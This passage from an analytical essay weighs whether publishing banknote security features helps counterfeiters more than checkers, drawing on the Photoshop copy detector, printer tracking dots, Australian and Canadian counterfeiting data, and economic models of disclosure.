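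The group's solution was to send people elsewhere. Its website links to each country's rules, and central banks provide approved images in countries where the software restricts copying. A European Central Bank official discussed complaints about the supply of these images in an email that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, later made public. The official advised that anyone who wanted images should still ask the central bank. This arrangement is reasonable for publishers who can wait, but less so for a newspaper designer who needs an image that evening.

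### The attempt to make it compulsory

Counterfeiters can evade a voluntary system by using a product that doesn't include it. In an opinion from December 2000, the European Central Bank (2001) noted that a requirement to install copy-blocking devices in colour copiers and similar machines was still under consideration. It had first raised the matter in 1998.

A 2003 proposal went much further. It would have required manufacturers and importers to include counterfeit deterrence technology in any equipment or software sold in the European Union that could capture, transfer, manipulate or produce digital images for counterfeiting. Murdoch and Laurie report that the consultation closed on 19 December 2003, a few weeks before most people learned that Photoshop already contained such technology.

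In *Euro banknotes* (August 2004), the European Central Bank publicly supported an EU-wide law that would make the group's software mandatory. Press reports predicted legislation by the end of that year.

Open-source software was the hardest problem. Anyone can read and change the source code of an open-source program, and some popular licences require whoever distributes the program to provide all of its code. A developer could not build a secret detector into a program under such a licence. Publishing the detector's source code would solve the licensing problem, but users could then remove the detector.

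In *Eurocrats order software to include do-not-copy-currency feature* (McCullagh, 2004), a message to a technology policy mailing list, the journalist Declan McCullagh pointed out that the proposal relied on users being unable to modify their own software and on its developers being subject to European law. Neither was generally true of open-source programs. His example was GIMP, a free alternative to Photoshop, whose developers seemed to be students in California.

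Murdoch and Laurie also asked how far the requirement would extend. Image editors were an obvious target, but general-purpose tools such as programming languages and the Linux operating system can also handle images. They accepted that a removable detector might be good enough if the only aim was to prevent casual counterfeiting, but that is a modest benefit for a rule covering most of the world's software.

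No such law seems to have followed. A year later, the European Central Bank's *The euro banknotes* (2005) listed three main defences against counterfeits: security features, public education and police work. The bank's *Annual Report 2005* describes growing use of counterfeit deterrence systems but no requirement to install them. The group still calls adoption voluntary, although it says some countries are considering legislation, purchasing preferences or import restrictions.

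One possible explanation is that the central banks no longer needed a law once the largest manufacturers agreed to cooperate. A few companies made most of the scanners, printers and image editors that ordinary people bought, and a law would mainly have extended coverage to the products that were hardest to control.

### Still in use after twenty years

The system is still in use more than two decades after Murdoch studied it. In December 2022, two years before they had to decide, the central banks used an option to extend Digimarc's contract by five years. The contract runs until the end of 2029 and accounted for 41% of the company's revenue in 2025, according to Digimarc's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The European Central Bank (2025) confirmed in a legal opinion that the group still supports and uses such technology.

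Central banks have kept paying for the system, and they know more than outsiders about the counterfeits they find, so this is decent evidence that exposure did not make it worthless. Digimarc (2022) called the programme "mission-critical" when the central banks extended the contract, but it earns two-fifths of its revenue from them and is not an impartial judge of the programme's value.

The detector may also have changed considerably since Photoshop CS, even though the contract has continued. Digimarc describes its work for central banks as developing and enhancing the system as well as supporting it. If the detector has changed that much, the central banks kept the system going partly by changing it, and some of the money they have since spent may be due to the early exposure.

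Counterfeiting figures from the time show no sudden damage. The ECB counted these euro counterfeits around the exposure in January 2004:

| Period | Counterfeit euro notes removed from circulation |
|---|---|
| July to December 2003 | 311,000 |
| January to June 2004 | 307,000 |
| July to December 2004 | 287,000 |
| January to June 2005 | 293,000 |

This table supports only limited conclusions. The ECB also reported that counterfeiting stopped rising in October 2003, the month Photoshop CS went on sale. The detector in Photoshop probably doesn't explain this, because few people could have replaced their old software so quickly. Euro notes were also less than two years old. Counterfeiting had risen from zero as criminals got used to them, so it was likely to level off at some point.

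The lack of an increase after January 2004 is equally hard to interpret. The detector may have worked and not been weakened by publicity, or it may have prevented so little counterfeiting that weakening it made no difference. Anyone who still had an older version of Photoshop could use it to avoid the detector.

More recent figures have the same limitation. Authorities withdrew 444,000 counterfeit euro notes in 2025, one of the lowest levels ever relative to the number of notes in circulation, according to the European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). Better notes, better policing and the decline of cash could all have contributed.

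The system probably does stop some casual copying, such as by a teenager who scans a €20 note out of curiosity and gives up after seeing an error message. To deter such users, the detector only has to be more trouble than they expected, even if someone with Murdoch's skills could get past it. Publishing its general method would make little difference to people who were never going to read a technical paper.

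The detector is much less likely to stop someone who is prepared to look for other software, or who has professional printing equipment. It also does nothing to stop people who buy counterfeits instead of copying notes themselves. In its 2025 opinion, the ECB cited concerns about high-quality counterfeits and imitation security features on sale online, and about notes with altered designs.

The group could do more to settle the question without revealing its method, for example by publishing the share of seized counterfeits made on home equipment before and after manufacturers adopted the system. A fall in that share would be better evidence than a contract renewal, but it would not be conclusive, since home printing might have declined for other reasons.

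### Printer tracking dots

Colour laser printers and copiers can also print a hidden mark that helps police trace counterfeits but does not block them. Xerox and Canon developed it in the mid-1980s, partly to calm fears that people would use colour copiers to counterfeit money. The machine prints a pattern of tiny yellow dots, almost invisible to the naked eye, all over the page. The dots encode the machine's identity and often the date and time of printing. Police who find a counterfeit can read the dots and ask the manufacturer who bought the machine.

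The public learned about the dots in October 2004, when news emerged that Dutch police were using them to trace a gang of counterfeiters. Xerox had already described the technique in an American patent, but hardly anyone had noticed. The secret had lasted almost twenty years, compared with three months for the detector in Photoshop. The difference makes sense because a tracking dot doesn't trigger an error message, so the user has no reason to investigate.

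Murdoch and Laurie said in their talk that December that the dots deter through the threat of punishment, but that cheap inkjet printers are harder to trace. So the dots were never a complete answer to home counterfeiting, even while they were secret.

In October 2005 the EFF published the tracking code used by one series of Xerox printers. Its researchers had collected test pages from volunteers and worked out how a grid of dots recorded the printer's serial number and the time of printing. The EFF also published a list of printers that produced visible dots. It later stopped updating the list and warned that probably all recent colour laser printers leave some kind of tracking code, whether or not they print visible yellow dots.

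The EFF also obtained government documents about the technology, including a fax from the Bank for International Settlements. The secretary of the central banks' study group on copiers sent it to the Federal Reserve, the Bank of England, the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing and a Swedish banknote printer. The fax suggests that central banks were discussing copier technology with one another, but its cover sheet does not show their role in the tracking dots.

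Publication mattered more to innocent people with the printer dots than with the copy-blocking software. The dots were introduced to catch counterfeiters, but they appear on every colour page. A designer whose image will not open at least knows that something has happened, while someone who prints a political leaflet or leaks a document may not know that the page identifies their printer, and so cannot take the risk into account.

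Printers kept producing the dots after the EFF's publication. In 2017 an American news site published a scan of a leaked intelligence report, and readers quickly decoded the dots to find when it was printed. The FBI had already arrested a suspect. Its court statement relied on records of who had printed the report and did not mention the dots.

Researchers at the Technical University of Dresden released software in 2018 that can read and obscure several kinds of tracking dots. They wanted to protect people such as whistleblowers, but counterfeiters could download it too. The public had first heard of the dots about fourteen years earlier, so the early publicity did not quickly produce a convenient tool for evading them.

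## Did counterfeiters adapt faster when features were published?

Nobody has shown that counterfeiters adapted faster when features were published. Australia and Canada both told the public how to check their notes. Counterfeiters took 18 years to produce plastic Australian notes in large numbers, but only three or four years to do the same with some new Canadian notes. Over the same period, home printers improved, police raided counterfeiters and central banks issued notes of very different quality, so it is hard to isolate the effect of publicity.

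### Who makes counterfeits

Publishing a feature helps a counterfeiter only if he has the means to copy it and did not already know about it. The US National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) divides counterfeiters into five classes, with very different means:

- Primitive counterfeiters alter genuine notes by hand, for example by pasting new numbers onto a $10 bill to turn it into a $100. The paper feels right and may even have a watermark, though it will be the wrong one.
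- Opportunists use ordinary home office equipment. They are typically about 18 and print a few notes when they need them, most often $20 bills. Some print only one side, while others spend hours imitating security features with craft supplies.
- Petty criminals have similar equipment but counterfeit repeatedly, and may buy better paper and inks. The best of their notes include imitations of the watermark and the security strip.
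- Professional criminals often have training in printing and belong to a larger gang. They use offset presses, which transfer ink from a plate to a rubber blanket and then to the paper. They imitate all the main features to some degree.
- State-sponsored counterfeiters can make their own watermarked paper and special inks. They print on intaglio presses, as the US government does.

The council also published Secret Service figures for the 2005 fiscal year, which give the face value of the counterfeit dollars that people had accepted as genuine:

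| Production method | Main class of counterfeiter | Passed in the US | Passed abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink-jet printer | Opportunist, petty criminal | $29.2 million | $0.03 million |
| Colour copier or laser printer | Opportunist, petty criminal | $2.2 million | $0.01 million |
| Offset press in the US | Professional | $2.3 million | $0.07 million |
| Offset press abroad | Professional | $21.2 million | $0.7 million |
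| Intaglio press abroad | State-sponsored | $1.4 million | $3.9 million |
| Total | | $56.2 million | $4.8 million |

Ink-jet notes made up just over half of the value of counterfeit money passed in the United States. State-sponsored notes made up 2.5%, although they dominated the much smaller total passed abroad. They were an even smaller share of the number of counterfeits passed domestically, because they were all $100 bills. The figures cover only counterfeits the authorities recovered, and the Secret Service estimated that up to five times as much was in circulation.

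The features on US notes at the time worked mainly against people with home equipment. The council judged that they did little to deter professionals or governments. Police were the main defence against those groups, because large operations need stockpiles and distribution networks that investigators can find.

A leaflet about watermarks is of little use to a teenager with an ink-jet printer, just as it was to someone with a photocopier. A government with an intaglio press does not need the leaflet, because it can examine genuine notes in a laboratory. Petty criminals probably have the most to gain. They can imitate several features but none perfectly, so it helps them to know which ones a cashier is likely to check. But the council found that they were already sharing methods online for imitating features and getting past simple tests. These are more useful to them than central banks' leaflets,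 which do not explain how to do either.

### Supernotes

The best-known state-sponsored counterfeits are "supernotes", $100 bills that reproduce nearly every security feature. The US government believes North Korea was involved in making them. Press reports from 2005 put the amount passed since 1989 at more than $45 million. According to the National Research Council, supernotes would fool most cash handlers and even some machines, but the Federal Reserve and the Secret Service can still identify them.

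The Federal Reserve checks notes with proprietary machines that measure a wide range of features. A counterfeiter therefore has to get many details right without knowing exactly which ones the machines check, and presumably without a machine to practise on. The Secret Service also examines recovered counterfeits for traces of the production process. It can then use those traces to recognise other notes from the same source.

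These checks come late, though, because at least one person has already accepted a supernote as real money by the time it reaches the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve can stop the note from circulating further, but whoever holds it at that point bears the loss.

The first supernote was also caught by a person rather than a machine. An experienced cash handler noticed that it felt wrong. Feel is one of the most widely advertised checks on any banknote, yet the counterfeiters had not got it quite right, even with the right kind of press.

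### Australia's long delay

Australia has printed banknotes on polymer, a type of plastic, since 1992. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Recent Trends in Banknote Counterfeiting* (2019) dates the first polymer counterfeit to 1997, but significant volumes appeared only in 2010. By 2019 more than half of the counterfeits detected were polymer.

The central bank could not have kept this feature secret, since anyone holding a note could feel that it was plastic. Counterfeiters knew from the first day what they had to imitate, so secrecy cannot have caused the delay. The most likely cause was the difficulty of obtaining suitable plastic and printing on it well.

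Counterfeiting rose from 5–10 ppm in the early 2000s to 26 ppm in 2015, then fell to about 15 ppm in 2018. The central bank attributes much of the fall to police operations against a few large producers. Detections in Western Australia dropped sharply after police shut down one of these producers there at the end of 2017.

The quality of counterfeits also depended on which counterfeiters were still operating. In 2017 and 2018 around 40% of counterfeits were of high quality, and a small number of producers made most of these. By 2021 quality was at its lowest in a decade, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Recent Trends in Banknote Counterfeiting* (2022), and the counterfeiting rate had fallen to 9 ppm. Quality fell because police had caught the people who made the good counterfeits, even though the old notes had not changed and counterfeiters could still read how to recognise them.

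Some advertised features remained hard to copy throughout. In 2019 the Reserve Bank of Australia still described good imitations of four of them as rare:

- tiny printed text, which is legible under a magnifying glass;
- a faint coat of arms that appears when someone holds the note up to the light;
- shapes on the front and back that combine into a seven-pointed star against the light;
- raised intaglio printing.

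The $50 note with these features dates from 1995, so counterfeiters had more than 20 years to work on them. Publishing a feature is clearly not enough to get it copied well. But counterfeiters may not have tried to copy these features well. More than half of respondents in the central bank's surveys say they rarely or never check their notes, so a counterfeiter may reasonably decide that a perfect seven-pointed star is not worth the effort.

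Australia finished issuing a new banknote series with better security features in 2020. By 2022 the authorities had found only about 50 counterfeits of the new notes, all of low quality, even though the central bank had explained the features publicly. This is encouraging, but the old notes were still in use and were easier to counterfeit. Only 10% of the $100 notes in circulation were new, and one suspected counterfeiter was specialising in the old $100.

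### Canada's crisis and recovery

Canada had a much worse experience. In December 1989 its central bank began adding a foil patch to its higher-value notes that turned from gold to green when tilted. The patch had taken 16 years and millions of dollars to develop. Colour copiers could not reproduce it, and anyone could check it. According to *The Canadian Journey* (Moxley, Meubus and Brown, 2007), a history by the bank's communications staff, the patch protected the notes for most of the 1990s.

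Then a counterfeiting operation in Windsor, Ontario, produced $100 notes that imitated both the patch, which the public knew about, and the fluorescent elements, which were meant for people with ultraviolet lamps. About 70,000 of these notes entered circulation, according to the Bank of Canada's *Affidavit Regarding the prevalence and impact of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025). Between Windsor and Montréal, about 15% of shops put up signs refusing $50 or $100 notes.

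The bank's next notes made the counterfeiting problem worse. It had planned to print them on a new material with a layer of plastic between two sheets of paper, which could hold an image similar to a watermark. The supplier withdrew its offer in December 1999. In January 2001 the bank issued a $10 note on cotton paper instead, with three shiny maple leaves as an improvised substitute for that image. By 2004 counterfeits of the $10 note had reached 1,292 per million notes, compared with 601 per million for the older $20 note.

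In 2004, the counterfeiting rate across all denominations was 470 parts per million, according to *Counterfeit Currency in Canada* (2007), a report by Canada's national police, the RCMP. People accepted more than 648,000 counterfeit notes that year.

The central bank had already adopted a new strategy in 2002: more secure notes, public education, closer work with police and prosecutors, and faster removal of old notes. In 2004 it issued new $20, $50 and $100 notes with a holographic stripe, a watermark, a see-through number and a colour-changing thread. For the first time, it unveiled each note weeks or months before issue. It also trained shop staff, bank staff and police to check the features.

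The counterfeiting rate then fell quickly, to 133 ppm by July 2007. Moxley and colleagues report that the number of counterfeits detected fell by almost half between 2004 and 2006, and that nearly three-quarters of them copied older notes.

Some professionals nevertheless copied the new notes soon after they came out. In February 2006 police near Toronto arrested the distributors in a scheme that accounted for 40,000 counterfeits of the 2004 designs. In June they broke up another group, which was copying four denominations of the new series. The RCMP concluded that the new features had driven out hobbyists but that professionals had found ways to reproduce them. Hobbyists mostly kept copying the older notes, and their few attempts at the new ones were poor.

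The most skilled counterfeiters adapted within about two years, while counterfeiting as a whole declined. A central bank would have needed to track both how soon the first good copy appeared and the total number of counterfeits to see that the new notes had worked overall but had not stopped the professionals. The professionals did more damage in 2008, when they concentrated on the striped $100 note and more than 63,700 counterfeits of it entered circulation.

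Counterfeiting in Canada has swung widely over the longer record. The figures below come from the RCMP for 2004, the Bank of Canada's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2020) for 2010, and the RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency* for later years.

| Year | Counterfeit notes passed in Canada |
|---|---|
| 2004 | more than 648,000 |
| 2010 | 53,536 |
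| 2014 | 62,418 |
| 2015 | 16,445 |
| 2019 | 33,732 |
| 2022 | 15,332 |
| 2024 | 22,478 |
| 2025 | 42,204 |

The rate in 2010 was 35 ppm. Most of the recovery therefore came before Canada introduced its polymer notes, which the bank was planning to launch in 2011.

### How long each feature lasted

The two countries' histories give a rough idea of how quickly counterfeiters caught up with different notes:

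| Notes | First issued | Large-scale counterfeiting | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's 1954 series | 1954 | about 1967 | 13 years |
| Canadian notes with the foil patch | 1989 | 2001 | 11 years |
| Canada's $10 with printed maple leaves | 2001 | by 2004 | 3 years |
| Canada's $100 with the holographic stripe | 2004 | 2008 | 4 years |
| Australia's polymer notes | 1992 | 2010 | 18 years |

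The Bank of Canada made education part of its currency programme in 1997 and expanded it in 2004, and the delays in the Canadian rows shortened from more than ten years to three or four. Someone who looked only at those rows might blame publicity.

Better home printing explains the same pattern at least as well. The National Research Council reports that fewer than 20% of the counterfeiting operations US authorities shut down in 1995 involved digital equipment, rising to 93% by 2001. The council warned that digital printing was giving casual counterfeiters abilities once limited to professionals, and that the internet was helping them find special materials. Canada's maple leaf note, which had unusually weak features, reached the public during this shift.

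The Australian row is also hard to reconcile with blaming publicity. Australia's features were publicly known, and its polymer notes were in use throughout the years when Canadian notes were failing, yet they lasted longer than any of the Canadian notes.

The dates are too rough to support much more than this. The central banks did not use a common threshold for large-scale counterfeiting, and counterfeiters of the 1954 series had far fewer tools.

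### Counterfeiting in 2025 and 2026

The European Central Bank reports that 444,000 counterfeit euro notes were withdrawn in 2025, 20% fewer than in 2024. That is 14 for every million genuine notes in circulation. Most had no security features or only very poor imitations. The euro area has advertised its notes' security features for more than 20 years, so counterfeiting can be low even when features are public.

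The trade site CCentral's *counterfeit currency indicates national trend* reports that Canada's counterfeiting rate was 9 ppm in 2024, well below the central bank's target of 30 ppm. But the number of counterfeits passed rose by 88% in 2025. If the number of genuine notes hardly changed, that would put the rate at about 17 ppm. Police also seized 154,622 counterfeits before anyone could spend them, more than three times as many as in 2024.

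The printing methods have changed even more. In 2007 the RCMP described professional offset printers as a "dying breed", and their notes made up less than 2% of counterfeits. The police recorded 65 offset counterfeits in 2015 and 121,438 in 2025, about three-fifths of all the counterfeits passed or seized that year. Seizures make up most of the total, so a few large hauls could have greatly affected this share. Still, the increase suggests that organised producers, or importers who buy from them, are again a serious threat.

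New publicity probably did not cause Canada's 2025 increase in counterfeiting. The central bank did not unveil its next $20 note until September 2026, and counterfeiters had known about the existing polymer notes' features for years, including when counterfeiting was low.

Australian authorities are also finding more counterfeits at the border. Mitchell's *Surge in Australian Counterfeits from Asia* (2026) reports that they intercepted 57 packages of counterfeits with a face value of A$191,130 in the first six weeks of 2026. The official ppm figures do not include these notes, because nobody had spent them. The Australian Border Force's *Counterfeit crackdown $2 million in ‘cash’ that didn’t make cents* describes another seizure, worth more than A$2 million, and warns that the quality of counterfeits is improving. So a country's ppm rate can stay low while the supply of counterfeits grows,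 as long as customs officers keep finding them.

### Prop money

People still accept counterfeits that imitate no security features. The Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeit banknotes in circulation* reports just under 68,000 counterfeits in Germany in 2025. Some resembled the money film-makers use on set. People accepted these notes even though they had "MovieMoney" or "Prop copy" printed on them and no working imitation of the watermark, the hologram or the colour-changing number.

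Criminals used to pass this kind of note mainly as €10 and €20, but more of them are now €50s. Counterfeit €50 notes of all kinds rose by 17% in Germany in 2025, while the total number of counterfeit notes fell by 6.1%. This shift is a form of adaptation, since a €50 note brings in more change. Published descriptions of features did not cause it, because the makers ignored them. But a secret feature would not have helped the cashiers who accepted these notes either.

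If people can buy a meal with prop money that has "Prop copy" printed on it, many counterfeiters have little reason to learn how to make a hologram. Most euro counterfeits may therefore be poor partly because counterfeiters don't need better ones, and partly because better ones are hard to make.

### What would isolate the effect of publicity?

Canada changed its notes, its policing and its publicity within a few years, and the RCMP gives some credit to each. It also cites as a cause organised criminals' move into credit and debit card fraud, which by 2007 cost Canadians almost C$400 million a year, compared with about C$4 million for counterfeit notes.

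The timing only partly rules out policing as the cause of the fall. Canada's special anti-counterfeiting police teams began in 2006 and launched officially in May 2007, so they cannot explain the earliest part of it. But ordinary investigations had started sooner. One case in British Columbia in 2003 and 2004 involved about C$2.3 million in counterfeits, nearly a fifth of the national total for 2004. Closing an operation of that size would have lowered the figures even if the central bank had published no leaflets.

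There is some evidence that the leaflets and training worked. The National Research Council says that education in Canada dramatically reduced the number of counterfeits that cash handlers accepted, but it cites only a presentation by a Bank of Canada official and gives no figures. In the United States, a campaign for the new $20 bill raised public recognition of the note's features to 85%, but the council says nobody had measured the effect on counterfeiting.

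Comparing one year with the next can be misleading. The number of counterfeits passed in Canada fell by 74% between 2014 and 2015. Counterfeit $20 notes accounted for more than three-quarters of the fall, which suggests that a few large sources had stopped producing them. If the central bank had started a publicity campaign in January 2015, the campaign would have seemed very effective.

Comparing countries is no easier. In the years before 2019, counterfeiting rates ranged from less than 1 ppm in New Zealand to a peak of about 140 ppm in the United Kingdom. The Reserve Bank of Australia points to differences in crime, note security and cash use, and adds that counterfeiters often prefer currencies that many countries accept.

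The most careful study comes from the same bank. In 2022 the Reserve Bank of Australia estimated how much its new polymer series had reduced counterfeiting, using 198 monthly observations of individual denominations from 2016 onwards. Its model was:

counterfeits = δ × (share of new notes) + β × (cash deposits) + denomination effect + year effect + error

The denomination effect accounts for lasting differences, such as the greater appeal of counterfeiting a $50 note than a $5 note. The year effect accounts for changes that affect every denomination equally, such as a pandemic lockdown. Cash deposits are a proxy for how much people spent in cash. The remaining variation shows whether counterfeits of a denomination fell further as its new version spread.

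Counterfeiters of $50 and $100 notes did adapt faster when features were published. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of new notes was associated with about 70 fewer counterfeits a month, or around 5% of the recent monthly total. There was no clear effect for lower denominations.

This is decent evidence that the new series helped, but the model assumes that police work in a given year affects all denominations equally, and the bank describes a counterfeiter who specialised in one. If police arrested someone who made $50 notes just as the new $50 was spreading, the model would attribute some of the resulting fall in counterfeiting to the new note.

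The study also cannot separate the effect of publicity from the rest of the upgrade. The new notes had features that were harder to copy, and they arrived together with public advice explaining those features. The estimate of 70 fewer counterfeits reflects both changes, so publicity could have contributed most of the benefit, or it could have done some harm that the better features outweighed.

Forensic records could provide a better test. When the Reserve Bank of Australia assesses the quality of a counterfeit, it considers which features the maker imitated and how well. A central bank with such records could check whether counterfeiters copy the features it promotes before other visible features on the same note. If they consistently did, that would suggest that publicity guides their work. The comparison would need to account for how hard each feature is to copy, because central banks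 have good reason to promote the hardest ones.

A reserve feature, one already in the note but not yet announced, would offer a cleaner comparison because only the publicity changes. The bank could record how often counterfeits imitated the feature before and after the announcement. It would have to choose the date in advance, because an announcement made during a surge in counterfeiting would coincide with other emergency measures.

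A central bank could also test whether publicity makes shop staff reject more counterfeits by running a campaign in some regions before others. This would be a poor test of how much publicity helps counterfeiters, because a counterfeiter in Vancouver can read a leaflet meant for Toronto.

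## When does publishing a check help its users more than its attackers?

Publishing a check helps its users more than its attackers if people then check much more often and few attackers can use what they learn. The counterfeiting record is too muddled to measure these two effects separately. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists have instead worked out what each effect depends on, and they reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about what attackers already know.

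### Counterfeiters and shoppers respond to each other

Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, model a contest between counterfeiters and the people who might accept their notes. A counterfeiter decides whether to make fakes at all and how good to make them. Better fakes cost more but get past more people. His expected profit is

f(v) × x × F − c(q) − L

where F is the face value of the note and x is the number he expects to make. The chance that a recipient notices a fake is v, and f(v) is the share of his fakes that get into circulation. Making fakes of quality q costs him c(q), and L is the punishment he can expect.

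The person receiving a note decides how carefully to check it. Someone who accepts a fake loses money only if the next person catches it, because otherwise he unknowingly passes it on. He therefore tries to minimise

effort + κ × (1 − v) × δ × F

where κ is the share of notes that are fake and δ is the chance that somebody finds a fake the next time it changes hands. Quercioli and Smith call this the hot potato game. The more carefully other people check, the more each person gains by checking too.

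In this model, anyone can become a counterfeiter, so people keep joining until the profit is zero. The counterfeiters' costs and penalties therefore determine what share of fakes people must catch for counterfeiting to break even. The counterfeiting rate settles at whatever level makes people check carefully enough to catch that share. The more of a nuisance checking is, the more fakes it takes to make people bother.

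The paper includes a worked example without police. The cost of counterfeiting rises with the fifth power of quality, and the effort of checking rises with the third power of the chance of catching a fake. The counterfeiter expects to make two notes and to pay a penalty of $10. Putting US denominations into the formulas gives these results:

| Note | Quality of fakes | Effort per check | Chance of catching a fake | Share of notes that are fake |
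|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | none made | $0 | – | 0% |
| $10 | 0.91 | $0.09 | 47% | 10.9% |
| $20 | 1.13 | $0.39 | 70% | 11.6% |
| $50 | 1.41 | $0.85 | 84% | 7.2% |
| $100 | 1.64 | $1.16 | 89% | 4.5% |

Nobody counterfeits the $5 note, because passing two of them would only cover the penalty. The counterfeiting rates are unrealistically high, so only their pattern across notes matters. The quality of the counterfeits and the care people take in checking both rise with the value of the note, while counterfeiting is most common among mid-value notes.

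The model does not include publicity, but publicity could plausibly change two of its parameters. It makes checking easier, which reduces counterfeiting in the model. It may also make good fakes cheaper by showing counterfeiters which details to work on, which increases counterfeiting. If a leaflet halves the effort needed for any given check, the share of fake $20 notes in the example falls from 11.6% to 5.8%. If the leaflet also lets counterfeiters make notes twice as good for the same money, the share returns to 11.6%. For changes of this simple kind, publicity reduces counterfeiting when it helps checkers by a larger factor than it helps counterfeiters.

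### How well the model fits

Quercioli and Smith compared their predictions with Secret Service records of 5.6 million seized and 8.5 million passed counterfeits from 1995 to 2004, and with some older and newer totals. Police find seized notes before anyone spends them, while someone has already accepted passed notes as real.

The model predicts few passed counterfeits among the lowest and the highest notes. American data fit well at the low end. For every million genuine notes, people found about 2 counterfeit $1 bills a year, 19 fives and 72 twenties. The high end fits less well, because the rate fell to 50 for the $50 bill but rose to 81 for the $100. Quercioli and Smith point to the euro, which has larger notes. The rate for the €500 note was less than a tenth of the rate for the €200.

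The model also predicts that cheaper counterfeiting will put more fakes into circulation and lower the share that police seize beforehand. Cheap digital methods accounted for 14% of passed counterfeit $20 bills in 1995 and 98% in 2004. Between 1970 and 1985, police seized about 90% of counterfeit money before it circulated, but between 2000 and 2007 they seized only about 20%. The rate of passed counterfeits also rose.

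Quercioli and Smith present most of these patterns as the facts that motivated their model, so the model's fit to them is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. A harder test uses the counterfeits that reach the Federal Reserve after everyone else has missed them. The Federal Reserve found a larger share of the low-value fakes, although these are the crudest, which makes sense if people hardly look at a $5 bill. The pattern held up to the $50 and broke down at the $100, possibly because banks also struggle to detect the best fake hundreds.

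None of these data measure how much effort people put into checking or how publicity changed that effort. The model assumes that people never mistake a genuine note for a fake, but consumers in the German and Dutch experiment did so 8% of the time. Counting those mistakes would make checking less worthwhile than it is in the model.

In *Counterfeit Quality and Verification in a Monetary Exchange*, Bank of Canada economists Fung and Shao (2011) reached the opposite conclusion, that a higher cost of checking tends to reduce counterfeiting. In their model, sellers can stay out of the market. If checking is expensive, they will trade only when enough buyers have genuine money, so the market can function only with fewer counterfeiters.

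This objection is logically sound but seems unlikely to matter much for banknotes. Only 14 notes in a million are fake, which is too few to make a shopkeeper close the shop. Quercioli and Smith argue that counterfeiting at such low rates has almost no effect on the value of money, but they accept that it would matter if fakes were common. A magazine that receives thousands of AI-written stories might well stop accepting submissions from strangers, so Fung and Shao's mechanism may be more relevant to AI content than to cash.

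### When old notes stay valid

A new check protects only the items that carry it. The United States issued a harder-to-counterfeit $100 bill in 1996 but still honoured the old bills, so counterfeiters could keep copying those. Green and Weber (1996), in *Will The New $100 Bill Decrease Counterfeiting?*, asked whether the policy could reduce counterfeiting anyway.

In their model, people meet at random and trade goods for money. Everyone recognises a new note, but nobody who is offered an old note can tell whether it is genuine or fake. Traders sometimes meet a government agent, who takes any old note they hold. The agent replaces a genuine note with a new one and gives nothing for a fake. A trader who loses a fake can pay to make another.

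Green and Weber found three possible outcomes:

- Counterfeiting continues as before. This requires a low enough risk of confiscation, and sellers who would take an old note even knowing it was fake, because genuine money is scarce and they don't want to wait for it.
- Everyone refuses old notes as soon as the new ones appear, so counterfeiting stops at once. People refuse them because they expect others to refuse them.
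- People go on accepting old notes, but at some point it stops being worthwhile to replace a confiscated fake. Counterfeits then gradually disappear.

In a simulation of the third outcome, traders kept replacing their fakes until period 426 and then stopped. The stock of counterfeits stayed level until then and dropped sharply afterward, so someone judging the policy in period 400 would have called it a failure.

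The model's main weakness is its assumption that nobody can counterfeit the new notes, when Canadian professionals soon counterfeited the 2004 series. But it helps explain why most Canadian counterfeits in 2006 still imitated older notes, and why a new feature can take years to show its full effect. It also suggests that withdrawing old notes faster could do more than advertising the new ones, since every trader in the model already knows how to recognise a new note.

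### What attackers can find out for themselves

Secrecy achieves little if attackers can discover the secret by trying. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2001) gives the example of a pit covered in leaves. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but if he survives, he will walk around it next time and can tell his friends where it is. Hiding a defence therefore works best when an attacker gets only one try, learns little from it and cannot pass on what he learns.

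Mass-market software meets none of these conditions. A hacker can buy a copy, attack it at home as often as he likes and post the results online. Swire compares this to video games, where a designer may hide a way past a difficult barrier, but players share the trick almost as soon as the game comes out.

A hidden camera is different, because a burglar can walk past it many times without learning where it is. Of the two secrets that central banks and manufacturers kept inside office equipment, the detector in Photoshop was like a pit, and the yellow tracking dots were more like a camera. The dots stayed secret much longer.

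Defenders can also replace old defenses with new ones, so that attackers again know as little as they did on their first attempt. Changing a secret key does this, and announcing a reserve feature can too.

Swire later added the other side of the comparison, which is how much publication helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the 2004 article, which distinguishes four cases:

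| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open-source software: publish | Information sharing: weigh the two effects |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: publication changes little | Military secrets: keep hidden |

In Swire's view, publication has more to offer when there are many defenders, no private way to reach them and nobody who can give them orders. An army, by contrast, can tell its own soldiers where the mines are without telling anyone else. Shoppers and cashiers fit Swire's conditions very well, but the makers of banknote-sorting machines do not, because a central bank can contact them individually and bind them to confidentiality. So Swire's argument supports publishing level 1 features and sharing level 2 features privately, which is what central banks ended up doing.

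The table doesn't define how large an effect must be to count as "a lot". Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls the model "semi-mathematical" because it uses rankings of high and low instead of numbers. Members of a team could accept the whole model and still disagree about which box their detector belongs in.

Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* objects that the important choice is which secrets to rely on. This is Kerckhoffs's principle again, with two practical reasons for preferring a secret key to a secret method. Different users can have different keys, so losing one does limited damage. If a computer picks the key at random, the designer can also calculate how long an attacker would need to guess it, which nobody can do for a method. Armies hide their methods because they often have no alternative, since they can't encrypt a troopship's route, for example.

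Dave Aitel, a security specialist, argued on the Full Disclosure mailing list that secrecy is even weaker than Swire allowed, because an attacker can run any program as many times as he needs to (Aitel, 2004). Swire replied that the program may be on someone else's system, where the attacker does not have continuous access. Both were right, because attackers can test a downloaded detector without limit but not one that a company keeps on its own computers.

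### Attacks that come sooner without becoming more common

Researchers have measured how publication affects attacks in computer security, where people have argued for decades about whether to announce software flaws before a fix is available. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared flaws announced to everyone at once with flaws first reported privately, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms.

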